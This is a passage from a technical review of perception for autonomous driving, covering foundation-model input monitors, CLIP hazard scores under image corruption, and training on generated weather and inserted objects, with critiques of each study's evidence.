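Checking all 96 pairs takes about 50 minutes on one GPU, so a developer could run the measure after the usual comparisons and inspect the worst cases by hand. Safaei and colleagues recommend using it to question simulated evidence, not to approve it, because a low value rules out only one kind of error. The measure also requires a matching real photograph for every synthetic image. KITTI supplies these for ordinary driving, but they are hardest to get for the rare conditions that engineers most want to simulate.

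## Using CLIP and DINO features to flag degraded or unfamiliar images

Tests before release cover only the conditions that engineers thought of. While the car is driving, input monitoring compares each camera frame with the perception network's training images and raises an alarm if the frame is too different. The car could then slow down or hand over to a driver.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built such monitors from pretrained image models:

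1. A frozen image encoder turns each training image into a feature vector.
2. A statistical model learns how these vectors are distributed.
3. The encoder processes each new frame, and the statistical model scores how typical its vector is.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

The monitor never looks inside the perception network, so it also works when a supplier keeps that network secret.

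The simplest score is the cosine similarity between the frame's vector f and the mean training vector. This works poorly if the training images form several clusters, such as tunnels and open streets, because a frame between two clusters can be close to the mean without resembling any training image. A normalising flow avoids the problem by estimating the density of training vectors around f:

$$\log p(f) = \log \mathcal{N}\bigl(g(f);\,0, I\bigr) + \log\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

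Here g is an invertible network trained to map the training vectors to a standard normal distribution. The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. Suppose the features were single numbers with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Then g(f) would be (f − 5) / 2, and the correction would be log ½, or −0.69. A frame with f = 5 would score −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.61, and one with f = 11 would score −5.42 − 0.69 = −6.11, so the second is much less typical.

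### Nineteen encoders and five scores

Keser and colleagues tested 19 encoders from the CLIP, original DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO families. Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects named in a text, but the monitor used only its image encoder. They paired each encoder with five scoring methods: the average similarity to all training vectors, the similarity to their mean, a one-class support vector machine (which learns a boundary around the training vectors), a Gaussian mixture (which describes them as several bell-shaped clusters) and a normalising flow.

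Most monitors were trained on the Cityscapes training images and treated the validation images as familiar. Some of the unfamiliar objects came from Lost and Found, a dataset of German streets with cargo and other small obstacles on the road, and others came from the Cityscapes images into which Loiseau and colleagues had inpainted objects. The changed conditions were synthetic fog, rain and lens flare on Cityscapes, and real fog, night, rain and snow in ACDC. For the ACDC tests, the monitors were trained on ACDC's clear-weather images, so a different camera or country could not cause the alarms.

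The main measure, FPR95, is the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where a "positive" is a familiar image, so a false positive is a missed alarm. The table gives FPR95 for the normalising flow with one encoder from each family.

| Test images | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (ResNet-50x64) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
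|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles (Lost and Found) | 16 | 37 | 59 | 46 |
| Inpainted objects | 2 | 43 | 65 | 69 |
| Synthetic fog, light | 36 | 67 | 52 | 83 |
| Synthetic fog, dense | 0 | 21 | 9 | 54 |
| Synthetic rain | 0 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5 | 47 | 33 | 80 |
| ACDC fog | 8 | 4 | 35 | 46 |
| ACDC night | 2 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
| ACDC rain | 35 | 22 | 58 | 58 |
| ACDC snow | 4 | 3 | 34 | 28 |

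Grounding DINO with a normalising flow performed best overall, and it also beat seven established methods that rely on the segmentation network's own outputs, features or gradients. The best of the seven, GradNorm, missed only 6% of the dense fog images but 43% of the real obstacles and 94% of the inpainted objects.

Grounding DINO, the best encoder, needed the flow to perform well. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance level. On the inpainted objects, Grounding DINO had an AUROC of 0.61 with the similarity to the mean and 0.99 with the flow. CLIP's largest ResNet had 0.93 with the similarity and 0.94 with the flow, so its features were easier to use but less sensitive.

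Keser and colleagues credit the Swin Transformer architecture, but their control suggests that the training data mattered too. A Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet, also paired with a flow, missed 44% of the real obstacles and 53% of the inpainted objects. Grounding DINO was trained to locate objects, which may be why it detected new ones.

The winner's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because it was the best of 95 combinations on the test data. On real fog, rain and snow, CLIP did slightly better. Among the real conditions, Grounding DINO did worst on rain. Keser and colleagues explain that the ACDC rain images mostly show wet roads, while the synthetic rain puts drops on the lens. Wet roads change the image less, though they also matter for driving.

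DINOv2 was the weakest family in most of these tests, although it was among the best backbones for segmentation in bad weather. *The Constant Eye* (2026) compares DINOv3 features of one driving scene under several appearances and finds that they barely change. Similar stability in DINOv2 could explain both results, since it would help a network find the road in snow but make the snow itself harder to detect. DINOv2's pretraining images also included Cityscapes and ACDC, which may have made images from both datasets harder to flag as unfamiliar.

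*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such failures are built into feature-based monitoring. These methods measure whether an image's features are unusual, which is different from whether the image is unusual. If the encoder gives a foggy and a clear street the same features, no statistical model of those features can tell them apart.

### Alarms at 10 frames a second

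The threshold in these tests rejects 5% of familiar images, so a camera recording 10 frames a second on ordinary roads would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Real alarms would be hard to pick out among the false ones. Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows an unfamiliar obstacle and the monitor catches 84% of those frames, as the winning combination did on Lost and Found. In an hour of 36,000 frames, 36 would show an obstacle and the monitor would catch about 30. But it would raise about 1,800 alarms in total, so only one in 60 would be real.

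Requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms to between four and five an hour if frames were independent. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so an odd but harmless building would trigger all three alarms, and the real reduction would be much smaller. A stricter threshold would also cut false alarms, but it would lead to more missed obstacles.

Speed is another constraint. Keser and colleagues measured 16 full-resolution frames a second for the winning encoder on an A40 data-centre GPU. That is enough for one camera at 10 frames a second, but not for six. They suggest checking only some of the frames or shrinking them first.

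A monitor is useful only if its score predicts mistakes. Keser and colleagues tested this by running segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on images from the Indian Driving Dataset and ranking the images by the monitor's score. A network with a ResNet-50 backbone had an mIoU of 43.6 on all the images and 49.4 on the quarter the monitor scored as most familiar, so the score does predict errors to some extent.

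At the 95% threshold, though, the same monitor rejected practically every Indian image. In a car, it would have sounded almost continuously, on the frames the network handled best as well as the worst. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement also assumes something else handles the rejected 75% perfectly.

### A hazard score from CLIP

CLIP can also judge what a frame shows. In June 2026, Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested whether its judgment of road hazards survives image degradation. The hazard score compares the image with a set H of six hazard descriptions, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and a set N of five ordinary ones, such as "a clear lane ahead":

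$$\Lambda(x) = \max_{h\in H} f(x)\cdot g(h) \;-\; \max_{n\in N} f(x)\cdot g(n)$$

Here f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders. If the closest-matching hazard description has a similarity of 0.25 and the closest-matching ordinary one 0.23, the score is 0.02. Any positive score counts as a hazard.

Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, had already tested a similar score against human judgment. They used about 200 dashcam clips in which people had marked when a hazard was present, along with ordinary driving footage. With prompts for seven kinds of hazard and a general hazard prompt, the system raised an alarm in 99% of the hazard clips but also in 66% of the ordinary ones. Requiring the general prompt and a specific one to agree lowered these rates to 92% and 30%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Greer and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same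 labelled clips.

The score did worst on emergency scenes. It also did poorly on road debris, which may be too small to see once the image is shrunk for encoding. The results depended heavily on wording. Greer and colleagues measured how well construction-zone alarms matched the marked times on a scale from 0 to 1. The result fell from 0.56 to 0.31 when they replaced "road work ahead" with "construction zone" and changed the ordinary description it was compared with.

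### Embedding drift and changed verdicts

Richards applied seven corruptions, each at five severities, to 2,000 BDD100K images. For every corrupted image, Richards recorded how far CLIP's image vector moved (the embedding drift, Δ), how much the hazard score changed, and whether the verdict flipped between hazard and no hazard.

The table gives the rank correlation between the drift and the change in score. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger drift always came with a larger change. The other columns are percentages of all corrupted images.

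| Corruption | Rank correlation | Verdict flipped | Hazard to no hazard | No hazard to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Downsampling | 0.62 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 |

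Motion blur flipped the most verdicts, nearly a quarter, mostly from hazard to no hazard. Occlusion had the opposite effect, perhaps because the covered area resembles an obstacle or hides the clear road. An average over all corruptions would obscure this difference, which matters because missed hazards and false alarms need different remedies.

Richards calls the two kinds of flip false negatives and false positives, but the images had no hazard labels. Flips are counted against CLIP's classification of the clean image, which may be wrong, so some flips could be corrections. The flip rates also depend on the chosen severities. The strongest settings were a 25-pixel motion blur and an occlusion covering 60% of the image, and there is no way to tell whether these are equally severe. The ranking of the corruptions is therefore less certain than the direction of the flips.

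The weak correlations have a geometric explanation. As long as the best-matching hazard description h\* and ordinary description n\* stay the same, the change in the score has an upper limit:

$$|\Lambda(x) - \Lambda(x')| \;\le\; \|g(h^*) - g(n^*)\|\,\Delta$$

Here x′ is the corrupted image. The score changes only when the image vector moves parallel to the line between the two text vectors. Richards estimated the factor in front of Δ at 0.70 to 1.10, depending on the prompts. The largest measured score changes were only about 0.05 to 0.07 times the drift, so the corruptions moved the image vectors almost entirely at right angles to that line.

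Whether a verdict flips also depends on how close the clean score was to zero, so the size of the embedding drift alone does not determine it. With a factor of 0.07, a drift of 0.2 can change the score by up to 0.014, enough to flip a clean score of 0.01. A drift of 0.6 can change it by at most 0.042, so a clean score of 0.05 would keep its verdict.

In the experiment, JPEG compression moved the embedding substantially but had comparatively little effect on the decision, while motion blur and occlusion changed the score a lot relative to how far they moved the embedding. An alarm based only on embedding drift would therefore be too sensitive to compression and not sensitive enough to blur and occlusion. Measuring the change in the score avoids this problem but requires a clean copy of each image, which a car on the road doesn't have.

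### Training a monitor on the detector's mistakes

Another approach is to train the monitor to recognise images on which the detector fails. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for YOLOv8 on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They labelled each image by whether the detector had missed any person in it. Their monitor turns the detector's internal features and a DINO vector of the whole image into two short vectors and measures the angle between them. Training makes the angle small when the detector found everyone and large when it missed someone.

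Three scores that measure the unfamiliarity of the detector's features were barely better than guessing at predicting missed people in familiar images, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. The trained monitor reached 0.93. Most of the detector's misses thus occurred in images that looked normal, where an alarm for unfamiliar input does not help.

With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. With a classifier trained on the same labels but given only DINO features, the figure was 69.1%, so the monitor needs the detector's features too. Replacing DINO with CLIP made almost no difference.

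The advantage shrank in unfamiliar conditions. Without a monitor, the detector found 66.1% of the people in photographs of rain, snow and fog. It found 71.4% with the trained monitor and 68.3% with the best unfamiliarity score. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold chosen on ordinary photographs, as a car would have to in weather for which it has no labelled images.

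## Training on generated weather and lighting

A monitor can warn that the perception network may be failing, but it doesn't improve the network. Engineers can improve it by training it on altered or generated images of weather and lighting missing from its training data. Generators are slow and can change what is in the scene, so they are worth using only if they work better than hand-made augmentation, which alters training images with fixed formulas, for example to darken them or add haze.

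### Hand-made augmentation from day to night

Xie and colleagues measured how much it helps to train on the corruptions in their RoboBEV benchmark. They trained FCOS3D, a camera-based 3D detector, on the daytime scenes of nuScenes, once with only the original images and once with corrupted copies added. They tested both versions on real night scenes, then repeated the experiment with dry scenes for training and rainy scenes for testing. The table gives the NDS.

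| Trained on | Tested on | Original images | With corrupted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 0.3867 | 0.3883 |
| Day | Night | 0.0854 | 0.1245 |
| Dry | Dry | 0.3846 | 0.3854 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.3203 | 0.3302 |

Augmentation did not reduce performance in the familiar conditions, and it raised the night NDS by 46%. The night mAP rose only from 0.016 to 0.027, which added 0.005 to the NDS. The other 0.034 came almost entirely from better estimates of the size and attributes of the few objects the detector found. The same detector had an mAP of 0.307 by day, so it still missed nearly all objects at night.

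### PØDA and WeatherDG

In 2023, Fahes, Vu and colleagues published PØDA, which uses a sentence such as "driving at night" to guide changes to the features inside a segmentation network. It needs no real or generated images of the new condition. The frozen backbone is CLIP's image encoder, so CLIP can compare the network's features with the sentence.

Let f be one channel of the feature map that an early layer computes for a daytime image, with mean μ(f) and standard deviation σ(f) over all positions. PØDA gives the channel a new mean μ and a new standard deviation σ:

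$$f' = \sigma\,\frac{f-\mu(f)}{\sigma(f)} + \mu$$

The rest of the CLIP encoder turns the changed features of all channels into one image vector e(f′). PØDA adjusts μ and σ for every channel to bring this vector closer to the sentence's vector t, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\mu,\sigma) = 1 - \frac{e(f')\cdot t}{\|e(f')\|\,\|t\|}$$

If a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6 at three positions, and the search halves its standard deviation and lowers its mean from 4 to 1, the values become 0, 1 and 2. The third position still has the highest value, so the layout stays the same and the original labels remain valid. PØDA stores many such pairs of means and standard deviations, then fine-tunes the segmentation head on daytime features restyled with them.

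PØDA raised the mIoU of a network trained on Cityscapes from about 18 to 25 on ACDC's night images and from about 38 to 42 on its rain images. It beat a method that used CLIP to restyle the images themselves. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because PØDA used a small ResNet-50 backbone and Rein with DINOv2 later scored 70.6 mIoU on ACDC's night images without any night augmentation. PØDA also applies one mean and one standard deviation to each whole feature channel, so it cannot add the glare of one headlight or hide one kerb under snow.

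*WeatherDG* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024) returned to generating images. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on patches of a single Cityscapes photograph so that the output would look like a frame from a car's camera. To write the prompts, one language model then chose an object such as a motorcycle, a second added weather and a time of day, and a third described the scene in detail. The first model picked rare classes more often, based on class frequencies in ACDC's labels, which gave the method some information about one of its test sets.

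The generated pictures show new scenes, so they have no labels. Qian and colleagues therefore trained with HRDA, a domain-adaptation method in which the network labels the new images itself. With an MiT-B5 backbone, the score rose from 46.3 to 60.2 on ACDC and from 49.8 to 57.4 on BDD100K. Night images remained difficult, with a score of 38.7.

The weather in the generated images explains only part of such gains. In a breakdown with DAFormer, an older adaptation method, more than half of the improvement on ACDC came before any prompt mentioned the weather. The score was 47.8 without generated images and 50.8 with images from the plain prompt "A photo of" followed by a class name. Choosing rare classes more often raised it to 51.5, and adding weather, time of day and detailed descriptions to the prompts raised it to 53.3.

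The advantage also depends on the backbone and the method used for comparison. With ResNet-50, WeatherDG averaged 38.2 over three test sets, compared with 37.9 for SHADE, which creates new styles from those of the training images. The MiT-B5 comparison does not include SHADE or hand-made weather augmentation.

### Cosmos-Drive-Dreams

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, generate labelled videos with a driving world model from NVIDIA. A world model here is a video generator that produces driving scenes from a layout, text or earlier frames. This one has seven billion parameters and trained further on about 20,000 hours of driving. The pipeline works as follows:

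1. A program takes the labels of a real recording, including 3D boxes, lane lines, road boundaries, poles, signs and traffic lights. It projects them into the camera's view, frame by frame, to make a layout video.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrites the caption of the recording for seven conditions: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. Its instructions are to keep the scene and the action the same.
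3. The world model generates a four-second front-camera video for each caption. A ControlNet branch makes it follow the layout. A second model can extend the first 57 frames to the car's other cameras.
4. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, watches each video and rejects those with obvious flaws, such as objects that vanish or change shape. It rejected 3%.

The layout contains the lane lines, so the generator has the information to keep them in place. But it isn't given the original photographs, so it has to fill in whatever the labels leave out, such as shopfronts and trees. One rewritten caption describes palm trees lightly dusted with snow.

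The low rejection rate is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. The vision-language model's instructions cover only the video and its visible flaws, not the layout. If the generator never drew a labelled car, nothing would vanish or look distorted, so the video could pass.

Ren and colleagues trained LATR, a single-camera lane detector, on 2,000 real clips and tested it on 2,800 others with varied weather. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the two augmented columns, each training epoch used one synthetic clip for every real one. The hand-made augmentation came from the Albumentations library.

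| Test clips | Real clips only | With hand-made augmentation | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 |

Hand-made augmentation did slightly better overall with half as many synthetic clips, scoring 0.548, while generated clips scored 0.564. Generated clips therefore lead by about 0.02, and hand-made augmentation alone achieves between a third and just over half of the total gain. Judges in the study by Ruck and colleagues almost always rejected the augmentation library's rain, snow and night images as unrealistic, so images evidently don't have to look real to be useful for training.

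Every detector trained for 15 epochs, but an epoch with one synthetic clip per real clip contains twice as many clips. Unless Ren and colleagues compensated for this, which they do not mention, the detector trained only on real clips had half as many training steps as the other two. The detectors in the two augmented columns used the same mixing ratio, so the gap between them is better evidence for the generator than the gap from the first column. The next section describes an experiment that keeps training length equal.

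The gain from generated clips shrinks as the amount of real data grows. Adding one generated clip for every two real ones raised the F1 in fog by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips, but by only 2.4% with 20,000.

3D detection shows the same trend. Ren and colleagues trained BEVFormer, a detector that combines camera images over time, for 12 epochs. They scored it on vehicles with LET-AP, a version of average precision that tolerates errors in distance, which cameras estimate poorly. The detectors in the table used the front camera and one generated clip per real clip.

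| Real clips | Test clips | Real only | With generated clips | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | All | 0.299 | 0.337 | 13% |
| 20,000 | All | 0.459 | 0.489 | 7% |
| 2,000 | Fog | 0.265 | 0.308 | 16% |
| 20,000 | Fog | 0.418 | 0.442 | 6% |
| 2,000 | Night | 0.285 | 0.321 | 13% |
| 20,000 | Night | 0.448 | 0.478 | 7% |

Training on ten times as many real clips raised the overall score by 0.160, about four times the gain from adding generated clips to the original 2,000. The detection experiments include no comparison with hand-made augmentation, and they raise the same doubt about training length. If hand-made augmentation helps detection as much as it helps lanes, the generator contributes less than the table suggests.

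The gains were also small outside this setting. With all six cameras and 2,000 real clips, LET-AP rose from 0.333 to 0.335 with one generated clip per real clip, and to 0.345 with one for every two real clips. On the Waymo dataset, it rose from 0.625 to 0.627 and 0.634, respectively.

The largest improvement came from a different experiment, in which Ren and colleagues added all their generated front-camera videos to 1,000 human-labelled clips. This raised LET-AP by 14.5 points, about as much as having 9.3 times as many real clips would have. But the layouts for the generated videos came from 52,000 other real recordings with automatic labels. The detector therefore learned from thousands of new traffic scenes as well as from new weather, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Training on the 52,000 real videos would be the natural comparison.

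### Generated weather on top of Rein

The hand-made augmentation may have succeeded in the lane experiment largely because the starting network was weak. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) started from a strong network, Rein. The paper had to overcome a lack of matched pairs for learning to translate images between sun and rain, since no camera records the same traffic in both.

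They made the pairs in CARLA by recording a clear-weather drive and replaying every car and pedestrian in fog, rain and darkness. CARLA's images look artificial, so ALDM, a diffusion model guided by a segmentation map, redrew them. It also added snow, which CARLA lacks. ALDM often distorted small or complex objects, and Shapiro and colleagues therefore blended its image with CARLA's at every pixel:

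$$I_B = w\,I_D + (1-w)\,I_S$$

Here I<sub>D</sub> is the diffusion image, I<sub>S</sub> is the image from the CARLA simulator, and the weight w depends on the pixel's class. The weight is 0.9 for buildings, 0.8 for road, 0.3 for pedestrians and 0.1 for cars. If a pixel on a car has a brightness of 200 in the diffusion image and 100 in the simulator image, its brightness in the blend is 110, so the car stays close to its simulated form.

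Shapiro and colleagues trained DAUNIT, a generative adversarial network, on the blended pairs, then used it to translate ACDC's real clear-weather photographs into bad weather. They describe the method as needing no data from the target conditions, but they matched the colours of the blended images to 20 unlabelled ACDC frames for each condition.

The final training set combined DAUNIT's images, hand-made augmentations, and images from a version of the pipeline that used ControlNet instead of ALDM and left out DAUNIT. The baseline was Rein trained on Cityscapes and ACDC's clear images. Every network in the table was trained on those clear images. The scores are mIoU on ACDC's real validation images, averaged over ten runs.

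| Images added to the clear ones | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Hand-made augmentation | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Hand-made and generated | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

At night, hand-made augmentation gained 2.8 points and the full set 2.7, so the generated images added nothing. The hand-made night augmentation only darkens the picture, shifts its colours and dims the sky, yet it achieved about two-thirds of the gain from real bad-weather images. In snow, both kinds of synthetic image achieved less than a fifth of the gain from real bad-weather images.

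The full set's higher overall score comes from clear weather, where it gained 3.1 points and hand-made augmentation lost 0.4. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the large share of synthetic images explains this. The augmentation baseline is strong, but they don't say how long the networks trained, so a longer run on the larger dataset could also explain it.

On ACDC's separate test images of bad weather, their network scored 78.6, one point above Rein trained on Cityscapes alone. Part of that lead may come from the extra clear-weather images, which were taken with the same camera as ACDC's. SoMA, a method that adapts to real, unlabelled bad-weather images, scored 78.8.

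Object detection gave a similar result. An EVA-02 detector trained on hand-made augmentations had an average precision of 32.5 across all conditions. Training on the best generated set, which left out the diffusion step, gave 33.0. The sets made with diffusion looked more photographic but gave 32.2 and 32.3. Training on real bad-weather images gave 36.4.

Detection scores for a single condition reflect the objects in the images as well as the weather. The detector trained on all of ACDC scored 53.0 in fog and 32.3 in clear weather, which Shapiro and colleagues traced to the clear images containing more small and difficult objects. The best training images for a condition are also not always images of that condition. Adding real fog images to the clear training set gave a score of 44.6 in fog, while adding real snow images gave 51.4 and adding real rain images gave 51.1.

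### FrozenDrive at night and in rain

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FrozenDrive*, found a much larger benefit from generated images at night. They based their generator on the observation that a diffusion model loses some of what it learned earlier when developers fine-tune it on driving data. Stable Diffusion's training images include plenty of snow, but nuScenes has none, so two generators adapted to nuScenes, DriveArena and MagicDrive-V2, produced weak snow when prompted for it. Their images had CLIP similarity scores of 0.228 and 0.218 with snow descriptions, compared with 0.195 for ordinary nuScenes images and 0.271 for images of real snow.

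FrozenDrive, which keeps all of Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and trains only a ControlNet and some small input networks, reached 0.251. The ControlNet receives the road map with 3D boxes, a depth map, the camera's index and the car's movement since the previous frame.

Other methods add trainable layers to make the six camera views agree with one another. FrozenDrive instead changes the input of the existing self-attention layers. These layers normally compare each image patch only with patches of the same image. FrozenDrive joins the patches of all six views into one sequence, so that a car crossing from one camera to the next can keep its colour and shape. It also adds the patches of the previous frame, which keeps consecutive images consistent.

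nuScenes has 44 cars for every bicycle, so Jeong and colleagues give rare objects more weight in the training loss. They multiply the loss at each pixel inside a labelled box by 1 + 0.02w, where w is the total number of objects divided by the number in the boxed object's class. The factor is 1.05 for a car, where w is 2.3, and 3 for a bicycle, where w is about 100.

UniAD, a driving network trained on real images, scored a detection mAP of 21.9 on nuScenes validation scenes generated with the weighting, 16.1 on scenes generated without it, and 38.0 on the real photographs. It therefore recognised far fewer of the labelled objects in the generated images. When a network is trained on such images, some of the labels are for objects that the generator drew badly or left out.

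The generated images were still useful for training. Jeong and colleagues trained SparseDrive, another driving network, on the normal-weather scenes of nuScenes, then continued training it on a mixture in which some scenes had been converted to night or rain. They tested it on 12 real night scenes and 12 real rain scenes. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of night or rain images | Night mAP | Night NDS | Rain mAP | Rain NDS |
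|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 15.2 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| Rule-based filters | 7.4 | 13.1 | 30.8 | 39.9 |
| DriveArena | 8.9 | 17.5 | 33.5 | 45.3 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 17.3 | 33.9 | 42.2 |
| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 25.0 | 35.2 | 44.3 |

At night, training on FrozenDrive's images nearly tripled the mAP, while the filters hardly changed it. In rain, the mAP started much higher and rose much less, and DriveArena had the better NDS.

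The first row appears to show the network after 100 epochs on normal scenes, before the 20 further epochs that the other networks received, so it does not control for training length. The four augmented networks shared a schedule, so comparing them with each other is safer. However, the filters are a weak comparison. Jeong and colleagues note that the filters introduce artefacts, and in rain they made the network worse than no augmentation did.

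This may explain why the filters failed here even though hand-made augmentation worked so well on Rein. The starting networks also differ, since Rein's DINOv2 backbone already handled many night images, while SparseDrive had learned from daytime driving scenes and could detect almost nothing at night.

The generator was trained on nuScenes, whose training set includes 2,863 real night frames and 5,060 real rain frames, all with labels. The driving network wasn't trained on any of these frames, but it learned from images made by a generator that was. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen in a condition that neither model had seen. It also doesn't compare training on the generated images with training on the real night frames.

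Each condition has twelve 20-second scenes, or four minutes of driving, so a few difficult streets could noticeably change the scores. Jeong and colleagues give no score for ordinary daytime scenes after the extra training, so it is unclear whether that training reduced performance in clear weather.

### RealWeather

A generator that copies weather from real footage would avoid the artificial look of simulators, but it faces the same lack of matched pairs. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, create the pairs backwards. They start with a real video of bad weather and remove the weather to get an approximate clear version:

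1. An image editor turns the first frame into a clear-weather scene. A world model then spreads that appearance over the following frames, guided by edge, depth and segmentation maps. SAM 3 masks puddles and snow in the edge and depth maps so that the generator does not draw them again.
2. The translator, a world model that takes a video as input, learns to turn the approximate clear video back into the real one. Its target is real footage, so it can learn effects such as tyre spray and moving wipers.
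3. The translator adds bad weather to real clear videos. It then learns the reverse task, recovering the real clear video from the altered one.
4. The reverse translator produces better clear versions of the bad-weather videos, with sun glare and motion blur. These replace the approximate ones in further training.

The result can still move a lane line or change a car. Ning and colleagues therefore added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a higher reward for keeping important objects in place. SAM 3 outlines the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input video x and the output video x̂. For each class k, the reward is the overlap of the two masks:

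$$r_k = \mathrm{IoU}\bigl(M_k(x),\,M_k(\hat{x})\bigr)$$

M<sub>k</sub> is SAM 3's mask for class k, and the total reward is a weighted sum over the three classes. Snow covers lane markings, so rewarding a perfect match in snow would teach the model to draw unrealistic snow. Ning and colleagues therefore leave out the weather prompt while computing the reward, which lets the video keep its original weather. They alternate this with ordinary training so that the model keeps its ability to change the weather.

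The average IoU rose from 0.54 to 0.69. For two masks of equal area, this means the shared part grew from about 70% to 82% of each mask. Some of the remaining mismatch may be SAM 3's error. But for a thin lane marking, even a small shift leaves little overlap and makes the original label wrong.

On 100 clear videos translated into fog, rain and snow, a vision-language model rated RealWeather's realism at 4.99 out of 5 and that of AutoAWG, another weather generator, at 4.82. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish good methods. On a measure of change in scene structure, where lower is better, RealWeather scored 0.04 and AutoAWG 0.03. These tests rate only the videos, not a detector or segmentation network trained on them, so the benefit for perception in real bad weather is still unknown.

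## Training on real scenes with inserted objects

A detector that misses bicycles or construction vehicles may need more examples of them, and engineers can supply these by inserting objects into real scenes. The scene's existing labels stay valid, except where the new object covers something.

The simplest version is copy-paste augmentation, which cuts labelled objects out of one image and pastes them into another. As *Gen-n-Val* (2025) recounts, Dvornik and colleagues trained a model to find suitable places for the pasted objects, but Ghiasi and colleagues later did better by pasting at random. X-Paste, a 2023 method, pastes objects drawn by Stable Diffusion, which gives more variety than reusing real ones. Pasted objects often have the wrong size or hang in the air, so newer methods draw the object into the scene:

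1. A segmentation model such as SAM outlines the object.
2. A program chooses a place where such an object could be.
3. An image generator renders it there with the right size, lighting and occlusion.
4. The program writes the new label, which consists of a class and a box, plus a mask for segmentation.

Methods that inpaint the object have to outline it after rendering, because it does not exist before.

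### Outlining the object

Petersen, Abati and colleagues (2025), in *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection*, measured how much an exact mask helps. They used Stable Diffusion to inpaint objects into nuImages, a driving dataset with 67,279 training images, and trained a small extra network to predict a mask for each new object. Without the mask, the program has to paste the whole rectangle, so the background around a traffic cone drawn in front of a construction vehicle covers part of the vehicle. The label also keeps the size of the requested box, even if the generated object is smaller.

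Using boxes instead of masks lowered the detector's mAP, here calculated from the overlap of 2D boxes, from 52.0 to 51.4. Trained without inserted objects, the detector scored 50.4, so using boxes removed more than a third of the gain. Masks from SAM gave the same 51.4 as boxes at full resolution. Petersen and colleagues suspect that SAM's general training does not fit these images well enough.

SAM's outlines of real road users need checking too. In *SAM-Enhanced Segmentation on Road Datasets*, Tahves, Bellone and colleagues (2026) prompted SAM with bounding boxes from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which has no pixel labels. They inspected the results for 6,400 images and kept 2,300 (36%). SAM has trouble with small, distant and heavily occluded objects, so the rejected images were probably harder than those kept, which would leave fewer difficult scenes for training.

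Tahves and colleagues gave pedestrians and cyclists priority over vehicles where two masks overlapped. If a cyclist's mask spills onto a van in front, this rule labels part of the van as a cyclist. Their best network scored an mIoU of 48.1 on clear daytime images, but the test labels also came from SAM, so the score partly measures agreement with SAM's mistakes.

### Choosing a place

Petersen and colleagues choose the class c, distance d, position (x, y), height h and width w of a new object one after another. They use a depth map D of the scene and a map S of its road, terrain and pavement:

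$$p(c,d,x,y,h,w \mid D,S) \approx p(c)\;p(d\mid c)\;p(x,y\mid d,D,S)\;p(h\mid d,c)\;p(w\mid h,c)$$

The program picks each class with equal probability. It then draws a distance typical for that class in the training data and picks a random point on the ground at about that distance. It bases the object's height on objects of the same class at similar distances, and its width on the usual proportions of the class. Choosing the distance first matters because the nearest stretch of road fills much of the image, so picking ground pixels at random would put too many objects directly in front of the camera.

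Position and size were about equally important. On nuImages at half resolution, the detector scored 37.8 without inserted objects and 39.2 with the full model. It scored 38.5 with random positions and 38.6 with random sizes.

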